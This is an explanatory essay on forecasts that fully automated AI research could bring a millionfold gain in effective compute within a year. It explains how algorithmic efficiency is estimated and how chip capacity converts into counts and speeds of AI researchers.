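# Six Orders of Magnitude of Effective Compute: What a Large Increase in AI Research Labour Would Mean in Practice

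## What is being asked, and why six orders of magnitude?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, mainly because companies bought far more computing power and their researchers found ways to get more out of it. Until recently humans did nearly all of that research. AI systems now do a growing share, and several forecasters have tried to estimate how fast AI would improve if such systems did all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety and security organisation Redwood Research, gave one estimate in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which Redwood published in June 2025. He guessed that the first year of fully automated research would bring a gain of about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, in a quantity called effective compute. He then asked what a gain of that size would achieve.

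The answer is not obvious, because effective compute is an accounting unit. Nobody can hire it or find it in a data centre.

### Compute and effective compute

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders are a factor of 100 and six are a factor of 1,000,000. Half an order is roughly a factor of three. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude because they can then add successive gains instead of multiplying them. For example, a tenfold gain followed by a hundredfold gain makes three orders.

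Developers use computing power, or "compute", both to train AI models and to run them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use to build a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute is the computing power they use to run the trained model. A developer trains each model once but needs inference compute whenever the model does work, such as writing a line of code, so inference compute limits how many copies can work at the same time.

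Training runs have grown by orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. By these estimates, training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 2019. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵.

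A count of operations does not measure the quality of the methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures this by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that reaches the same level with a tenth of the operations raises efficiency tenfold, without any new chips.

Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one number. Greenblatt uses Epoch AI's definition, which comes down to this: how much bigger would a training run have to be, using only the old methods, to match the new model? Suppose a company trains a model with 1,000 units of compute. A year later it has three times as many chips, and its researchers have found a method that needs only a fifth of the compute for the same result. The company trains its next model with 3,000 units. The old method would have needed 15,000 units to produce a model that good. Physical compute has tripled, and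 effective compute has risen 15-fold:

3 (hardware) × 5 (methods) = 15, or, in orders of magnitude, 0.48 + 0.70 = 1.18.

The company is invented, but Greenblatt takes 15-fold a year as the normal rate of recent AI progress. Five years at that rate multiply effective compute by 15⁵, or about 760,000, so he can describe the same gain as either six orders of magnitude or five years of progress.

Ryan Greenblatt said in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he thinks a developer limited to GPT-3's training compute could now build a model somewhat better than GPT-4. GPT-4 took roughly 30 to 130 times as much compute as GPT-3. If he is right, better methods alone have been worth at least one and a half to two orders of magnitude of compute since GPT-4.

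### When AI does the research

Greenblatt's question measures time from the full automation of AI research. He considers an AI company's research fully automated if the company could take all but five or ten people off research and development and, after a short adjustment period, progress would slow by less than 5%. He keeps a few people in the test because some small chore that AI cannot do might stop everything if no humans remained, and he did not want the definition to depend on that.

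Forecasters also use a weaker milestone called parity, which comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A company reaches parity when dismissing all its human researchers would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. Humans may still contribute a lot at that point, so forecasters expect parity before full automation.

No company is there yet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI has been less successful at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which leading models tried to discover a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt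 achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

Full automation matters because it creates a feedback loop in which AI models do the research that produces better models. While humans do the research, better models give them better tools, but the supply of human researchers still limits the pace. Once AI does the research, improved models make the researchers more capable, and more efficient models let the company run more of them on the same chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

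Chan and colleagues point out that the loop can run fast in software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of construction and manufacturing. They calculate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also list factors that could slow the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can last three months or more.

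The total depends heavily on the strength of the loop. In *Speed-up calculator*, a tool from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson made a quick estimate for a loop that helps but never becomes self-accelerating. Software would improve 3.3 times as fast as before, but AI as a whole only 2.1 times as fast, because he credits half of all progress to growing hardware and keeps hardware growing at its old rate. That is about two years of progress in one. Greenblatt's estimate of five years of progress in one would require a much stronger loop.

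### The estimate, and what has changed since

Six orders of magnitude is Greenblatt's median estimate, so he thought a smaller gain and a larger one equally likely. The estimate is for a company that automates its research and then goes as fast as it can. He called the essay more speculative than his usual work.

By "five years" of progress, Greenblatt means five years at the pace human researchers would have set, with their numbers and compute growing as they have in the past. AI has already begun to push progress above that pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.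 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same investigation that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Five years at the 2026 pace would therefore be a considerably bigger jump than Greenblatt forecast, and he warns against counting the same acceleration twice in this way.

He has barely changed the estimate itself. In the August 2026 interview, he put his median at four or five years of AI progress in a single year. He did not convert this to orders of magnitude, but at his earlier rate of 1.2 a year it comes to 4.8 to 6.

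He also explained why the task is harder than "five years" suggests. Ordinary progress comes partly from buying chips, and a company cannot buy five years' worth of extra chips in one year. He compared the task to going from GPT-3 to Mythos 5, a 2026 Anthropic model that he guesses took a little over 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute. To do that in a year, researchers would need all the methods discovered between the two models, plus enough further ones to make up for the missing hardware. He puts the total at very roughly eight years of algorithmic progress.

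He has revised the date. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to about 26%. In August he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031.

Aschenbrenner made a similar claim a year before Greenblatt's essay. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, for a gain of five or more orders of magnitude. His decade is twice as long as Greenblatt's five years because he counts only better methods, at half an order a year, while Greenblatt counts methods and hardware together, at 1.2 orders a year. Their forecasts are within about one order of each other, and Greenblatt's eight years of algorithmic progress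 are not far from Aschenbrenner's ten. This agreement is weak corroboration, since both start from much the same historical trends and the same picture of the feedback loop.

### The last jump of this size

Effective compute has already grown by a comparable amount once, between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Situational Awareness estimates that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and that better methods added another one to two. The total is 4.5 to 6 orders, or 30,000-fold to a millionfold, so six orders is the top of the range. Aschenbrenner uses 100,000-fold as his round number.

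To users, GPT-2 and GPT-4 hardly seemed like the same kind of product. GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences in a row. People shared a half-coherent story it wrote about unicorns in the Andes, which someone had picked from many worse attempts. It had trouble counting to five, and its summaries of articles were barely better than three random sentences from the text. GPT-3, the model between them, could stay coherent for several paragraphs and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly complicated programs, work through difficult school competition mathematics, and outscore most high-school students on university entrance exams. Aschenbrenner compares the change from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to that from a preschooler to a bright high-school student, though he admits the analogy is flawed.

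The comparison is useful for scale, but it slightly overstates the effect of effective compute. Part of what users noticed in GPT-4 came from techniques that Aschenbrenner counts separately, such as training on human feedback, which turned a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The jump to GPT-4 also took four years and came mostly from hardware, whereas the year after full automation would have to get most of its six orders of magnitude from software. That year would start with an AI that already matches the best human researchers, and no one has seen what five or six more orders of magnitude do from that point.

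### Effective compute, labour and results

Much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from treating a millionfold increase in effective compute, AI research labour or research results as a millionfold increase in one of the others. Effective compute measures a training run by how much compute older methods would have needed to match it. AI research labour is the amount of research work that AI systems do, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Research results are what this work produces, such as a more efficient training method, a drug or a better battery.

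A company can use a gain in effective compute to run more copies of a model, run them faster or make them more capable, so the gain does not turn into labour one for one. In Greenblatt's illustrative split, a millionfold gain yields about 4,000 times as much labour by headcount, and the rest goes into making each worker more capable.

The step from labour to results loses far more. Aschenbrenner, who is as bullish as anyone on this subject, supposes that automation would multiply research effort about a million times, but expects algorithms to improve only ten times as fast, because the new researchers would have to share roughly the same computers for their experiments. The million is his figure for the increase in effort, while his five orders of magnitude are what AI research at ten times the normal speed would produce in a year.

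The mix-up is easy to make in AI research because the field's main product is effective compute, which then provides more labour. Other fields lack this feedback loop. A more efficient training method does not shorten a clinical trial, for example. Chan and colleagues take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even AI systems far beyond human ability might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

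## How is effective compute measured, and how fast has it grown?

Researchers cannot measure effective compute directly, so they infer it from data on past models. They need each model's training compute, release date and capability. Developers often keep training compute secret, and most capability tests become too easy within a year or two, so all estimates of how fast effective compute has grown are based on limited data.

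### The calculation

Suppose a company has trained several models of different sizes with one method. They score 40 on a test with 10²² operations, 50 with 10²³ and 60 with 10²⁴, so each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. A year later the company trains a model with a newer method and 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scores 73. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Extend the old line until it reaches 73. That is 13 points above 60, or 1.3 tenfold steps, so the old method would have needed about 20 times 10²⁴ operations, or 2 × 10²⁵.
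2. Divide by the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the company actually used. The result, about 6.7, is the gain in algorithmic efficiency.
3. Multiply that gain by the threefold growth in training compute. Effective compute has risen 20-fold since last year's best model.

Researchers estimate the efficiency gain indirectly, as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital.

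The efficiency gain is calculated as what is left over, so errors in the other quantities carry over into it. Here, an error in the slope of the old line matters most, because the less extra compute adds to the score, the more of the improvement has to be attributed to better methods. If a tenfold increase in compute had added only eight points in the example, the efficiency gain would come out at about 14. If it had added 16 points, the gain would be about two, even with the same new model and score.

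### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

For some years, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an Epoch AI study that used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well language models predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

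That study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data stop in 2023. Its error bars were also too narrow. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by a researcher who worked on several of these estimates. The essay also acknowledges a weakness in one of its author's own papers, which treated all developers' methods as equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

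*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around the problem of tests becoming too easy by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the scale can link models that have few useful tests in common. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

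They then assumed that capability, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the slope, or how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in size but not in method, and they found enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average was k = 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is therefore

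e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This sixfold figure is the best-documented estimate for recent models, but the slope behind it comes from just 12 models by one company. The original Llama family gives a gain of fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 20-fold. Ho and his co-authors could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much and trust its figure less, though they had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, their estimate would be fourfold or fivefold. Across all three families, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, they got about ninefold.

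A simpler approach, which doesn't use the slope, is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. With so few models, however, one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which would extrapolate to an efficiency gain of more than 200-million-fold a year.

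Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the sixfold estimate, objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive Scher's result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, which made the next company to reach the same level look far more efficient by comparison. Shah accepts that this kind of catch-up progress is real. But Greenblatt's forecast depends on how fast the best methods improve, not on how fast followers can reduce the compute they need.

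The growth rate can be checked without a fitted scale by comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The essay's overall best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This is higher than sixfold mainly because it is meant to include all training after pretraining. The author says his estimate might change from day to day.

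### The price of running a model

These estimates concern the compute used to make a model. The cost of using one has fallen faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

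The price in that example fell much faster than average, partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for being first, until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a drop in the computing needed for an answer. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that losses also affect prices, since investors' money lets AI companies charge less than their costs.

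Estimates of progress also depend heavily on the choice of test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but by only 3.2 a year on another, AIME 2024.

A model can be cheaper to run even if it was trained less efficiently. The price of an answer depends on the size of the model, the amount of text it generates before it answers, the chips it runs on and the company's margin. A developer can train a small model on far more data than is efficient for its size, using extra training compute to make each answer cheaper.

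Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also reduces the compute needed to run a model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 3% of the training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in training efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also doesn't help a company get beyond the best model it already has, which is the kind of progress that a forecast of effective compute is about.

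So the 13-fold fall cannot replace the sixfold gain in a forecast, and multiplying the two would count many of the same improvements twice. The price of running a model matters instead for estimating how many AI workers a company can afford.

### Chips, and how little of them some models need

The supply of computing power has grown more slowly than either. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The total stock of chips had been growing faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That growth has since slowed, and Li puts the latest yearly figure at 2.6-fold in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 4.6-fold in Li's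 title refers to the capacity to run AI agents, which has grown faster because newer chips are better suited to that work.

Chip supply limits the whole industry, but it does not determine how much compute a company puts into any one model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI's publication of its pretraining record, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that this figure includes training after pretraining.

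These Claude models were released three years after GPT-4 and, based on Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, used at most about 12 times as much training compute, and perhaps less than 2.5 times as much. Training compute therefore grew by a factor of at most about 2.3 a year, yet the Claude models are far more capable. Better methods and data must explain most of the difference in capability.

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on backslashN's post that Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more. Kaplan did not give a yearly rate for algorithmic progress, and he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

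He also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models. Anyone who overestimates a model's compute will underestimate the efficiency of its methods, which affects the estimates above. The growth rate would not change if outsiders had overestimated every model by the same factor, but if they have overestimated recent models by a larger factor than older ones, algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than the published figures.

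### How long six orders take

At a steady growth rate, the number of years to a millionfold increase is six divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year.

| What grows | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold (Josh You) | 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2012–2023 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 3-fold | 0.48 | 13 |
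| Algorithmic efficiency, recent models (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 0.78 | 8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 1.0 | 6 |
| Chips and sixfold efficiency together | 15-fold | 1.18 | 5 |

The last row matches Greenblatt's 15-fold for a normal year of AI progress, and the sixfold row matches his eight years of algorithmic progress.

The match is partly luck. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the combined rate is only 7.5-fold and six orders of magnitude take about seven years, whereas tenfold efficiency growth gives a combined rate of 25-fold and takes a little over four. Ho and colleagues' own data are closer to the faster rate. The best models gained about 0.55 a year on their capability scale, which is roughly a 26-fold yearly rise in effective compute under their estimate of how capability increases with compute. Growth in training compute accounts for about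 4.5-fold of that, which is faster than chip sales have grown since 2024. Training compute could outpace the chip supply for a time because companies used a larger share of their chips for training runs, but that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation assumes that a better method helps by the same factor in small and large training runs, but this was wrong for at least one major advance, the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older kind of neural network for text that it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6. If the trends continue to 10²³ operations, the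 total gain from the LSTM to a modern Transformer exceeds 20,000-fold.

Most of that total comes from the Transformer and from a correction, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined added little, and about the same amount at every scale.

A developer that had stayed at 10¹⁵ operations would have gained only about sixfold from the Transformer. The rest of the gain came as companies bought chips and trained larger models, yet the usual accounting credits it to algorithms. This is a serious objection to forecasts like Greenblatt's, because a company in the first year after full automation would have many more researchers but not many more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of this problem, in which better algorithms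 raise capability only as long as the developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden large improvement in algorithms would achieve little until the developer had more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so their figure for 10²³ extrapolates by at least five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported that the same effect was negligible in its historical data. The experiments deserve more weight on this point because they can change the method while holding model size fixed. In historical data, newer models are usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a method from the effect of size.

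But both of the big changes are years old, and gains that depend on scale explain the latest progress less well. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute barely grew. Kaplan's figures also support this, since larger training runs cannot explain much of the improvement in models that stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection in principle but thinks its effect is small. In his invented example, a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Comparing the two at the larger scale would credit algorithms with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it came from growth in compute. Davidson guesses that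 AI companies instead compare their newest methods with those of a few months earlier, at almost the same scale, so the growing advantage of an old invention isn't counted.

If he is right, the objection largely doesn't apply to companies' internal figures. Most of those figures are private, however, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them. The objection still applies to the public estimates, because they compare models that are years apart and very different in size.

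### Data and training after pretraining

Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written data, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, whose essay therefore uses the term "software progress" instead. An AI system doing research might design better training tasks very quickly, but past gains that a company bought from thousands of human experts are weak evidence of how far research ideas alone would have taken it.

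Post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, is even harder to account for. It relies largely on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Pretraining is commonly measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and Kaplan stresses that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have practically the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower.

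A scale built from benchmarks does capture such jumps, but the compute equivalent it gives for them is doubtful. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. At their slope, that difference corresponds to about 20 times as much training compute. Some of the gain came from better methods and some from the extra compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, an amount outsiders can only guess at. Reasoning models also generate long chains of working before they answer, so part of their higher scores comes from inference compute, which a measure of training efficiency leaves out.

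Benchmarks can also overstate progress. Developers can tune a model to the tests, which raises its scores faster than its usefulness. Epoch AI's essay treats this as a reason for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

### Comparing across a millionfold gap

Even a perfect measure of one year's progress would not show what a millionfold increase means. To check directly that a future model had a million times GPT-4's effective compute, someone would have to train another model with GPT-4's methods and roughly 10³¹ operations. At their current growth rate, chip sales would take 15 years to rise a millionfold, so nobody will run that comparison soon.

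Researchers compare models of very different ability through a chain of models in between. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, while recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older, much easier one. Neither test can measure how far apart such models are, so the estimate depends on all the models and tests in between. Small errors in the yearly growth rate also compound. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year grows a millionfold in six years. At the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range for the yearly rate, it would grow 64-fold or about 16-billion-fold over the same period.

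Epoch AI tests the tenfold yearly rate by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different. It suggests that better data and gains that grow with scale explain most of the factor, but acknowledges that even these may not fully account for it.

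Gundlach and colleagues argue that a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to the old method and the scale that the researcher chooses for the comparison. Over a long enough gap, the rate may be impossible to calculate, because if the old method's performance levels off below the new model's score, no amount of compute would let it catch up.

Greenblatt's "five years of progress" is safer to reason with than his six orders of magnitude. People have used the models of five years ago and can compare them with today's, but converting that difference into orders of magnitude requires a growth rate that the best available studies cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

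## How many AI researchers would a millionfold increase give, and how fast would they think?

The number and speed of AI researchers after a millionfold increase in effective compute depend on two quantities. The first is how many AI researchers a company could run on the day it fully automates its research. The second is how many more it could run, and how much faster, for each tenfold gain in effective compute. Published estimates of the first differ by a factor of about 100. Estimates of the second differ by a factor of hundreds of millions over six orders of magnitude, but most of that gap exists because they count different things.

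### From chips to workers

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so tokens per second are a crude measure of how much thinking a data centre can do. To convert tokens into a number of people, a forecaster has to assume how many tokens equal an hour of human thought. Aschenbrenner assumed 6,000, or 100 a minute, which is roughly the pace of a person's inner monologue. He supposed that by 2027 AI companies would have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2024 such a chip cost about $1 an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. At those rates, the fleet would generate about a trillion tokens an hour, as much as some 200 million people thinking day and night. He set half the chips aside for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million people.

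Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides better data for the same calculation. It covers the 3.4 million chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems as of the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and estimates how fast they could run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The speed depends on the length of the text, because for every token the model generates, the chips must fetch its weights from memory, along with stored data on all the preceding text. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second in total. With 25,000 they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. These figures allow for real-world inefficiency, which Epoch AI estimated from 111 test runs of a nearly identical model.

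The middle case is closest to what AI agents do. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test built from recordings of real coding agents, whose requests averaged about 27,000 tokens of input. The headcount then follows in three steps:

1. Six billion tokens a second is 21.6 trillion an hour.
2. At 6,000 tokens per hour of human thought, that matches 3.6 billion people thinking at once.
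3. Chips can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so the total is about 15 billion full-time workers.

The same capacity could instead run fewer, faster workers. Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. At that rate the fleet could run about 170 million agents at once, each writing 21 times as fast as Aschenbrenner assumes a human thinks.

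Fifteen billion is nearly twice the number of people alive, yet nobody has noticed that much extra labour. The arithmetic is correct, but tokens measure how much a model writes, not what the writing is worth. Epoch AI estimates from reports of Meta's AI use that each of the company's 85,000 employees used about a million output tokens a day. By Aschenbrenner's yardstick, that is 167 hours of human thought, or 20 extra colleagues per employee, which would mean that Meta gained the work of 1.7 million people. That is hard to believe.

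A headcount based on tokens is therefore closer to an upper bound than an estimate, at least for current models. It would become an estimate if a model could do an hour of a good researcher's work with 6,000 tokens. Even full automation wouldn't guarantee that, since an AI could match the best researchers and still need ten times as many tokens.

Agents can be counted without measuring what each one can do. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents the compute produced over the next two years could support. Its estimate is tens to hundreds of millions on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion.

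The world's capacity to run agents is also growing. At the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Li found, the 170 million in the example would become nearly 800 million within a year, even if the model didn't improve. Researchers are also using more of this capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A year at that pace would multiply it about 4,000-fold, so it can't go on for long.

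### A million researchers to start with

Greenblatt's starting workforce is much smaller. He guesses that when a company fully automates its research, it will be able to run the equivalent of 20,000 parallel copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and each working at 50 times human speed. He builds the 50 from four factors:

- 3 for working all hours without getting tired
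- 5 for thinking faster
- 2 for better coordination
- 2 for adjusting the computing power to the task, or for handing parts of it to a cheaper and faster model

The product is 60. He rounds it down to 50, partly for a neat number and partly because he worries that he is overestimating.

The factor of 3 for working hours is cautious, since a 168-hour week is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour one. The coordination factor differs from the others because it makes a group more productive but doesn't help a single copy finish a thought any sooner. Without it, each copy does about 25 to 30 times as much thinking in a week as a person does. "50 times human speed" is best read as a rate of work per calendar week.

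Multiplying 20,000 copies by 50 gives a million worker-equivalents. Greenblatt compares this to a million researchers, each nearly as good as the best humans, who can merge in groups of 50 into one person who thinks 50 times as fast. For scale, the world has roughly ten million working researchers across all fields, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse.

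Davidson and Houlden start from almost the same total in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs at 30 times human speed, and their example has 30,000 such AIs, or 900,000 worker-equivalents. This is not independent support for Greenblatt's million, because they chose the figures to have a fixed definition to work with, and Greenblatt commented on their draft.

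Aschenbrenner's 100 million is a hundred times larger, and the Kimi example suggests that a million could be low. If an AI researcher needed as little compute as Kimi K2.6, 20,000 copies would take up about 1/8,500 of the fleet in the middle case, or 1/700 with the longest inputs. But one company owns only part of the world's chips, and it needs many of those for experiments, training and customers. A model that can replace the best researchers will probably also be bigger than Kimi and write more before answering. Greenblatt gives no calculation for the 20,000, so the starting figure could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The final headcount would then be wrong by the same factor, but the error would not change how many times larger the workforce becomes.

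### Six tenfold steps

For each tenfold gain in effective compute, Greenblatt supposes that a company gets three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and also more able. Here is his starting workforce after each step:

| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed (human = 1) | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million |
| 10-fold | 60,000 | 63 | 3.8 million |
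| 100-fold | 180,000 | 78 | 14 million |
| 1,000-fold | 540,000 | 98 | 53 million |
| 10,000-fold | 1.6 million | 122 | 198 million |
| 100,000-fold | 4.9 million | 153 | 742 million |
| 1,000,000-fold | 14.6 million | 191 | 2.8 billion |

Greenblatt's own totals are 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, or 4 billion worker-equivalents. The difference comes from rounding. He treats "three times" as half an order of magnitude, or about 3.16, so six steps multiply the number of copies by 1,000 instead of 729. He also rounds the gain in speed from 3.8 to 4. The rest of the estimate is too imprecise for this rounding to matter.

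The quantity of labour therefore rises about 4,000-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. The other 2.4 orders, a factor of 250, go into making each worker more capable.

The company can't always trade copies for ability, because some discoveries only make a model cheaper or faster to run. A company that cared only about ability would have to forgo those gains, and would end up with workers only slightly more able than under Greenblatt's split. He gives other reasons for expecting more copies. Some work benefits more from additional workers than from more able ones. The company will also want to fit several generations of models into the year, so it will have to shorten its training runs, which favours smaller and faster models.

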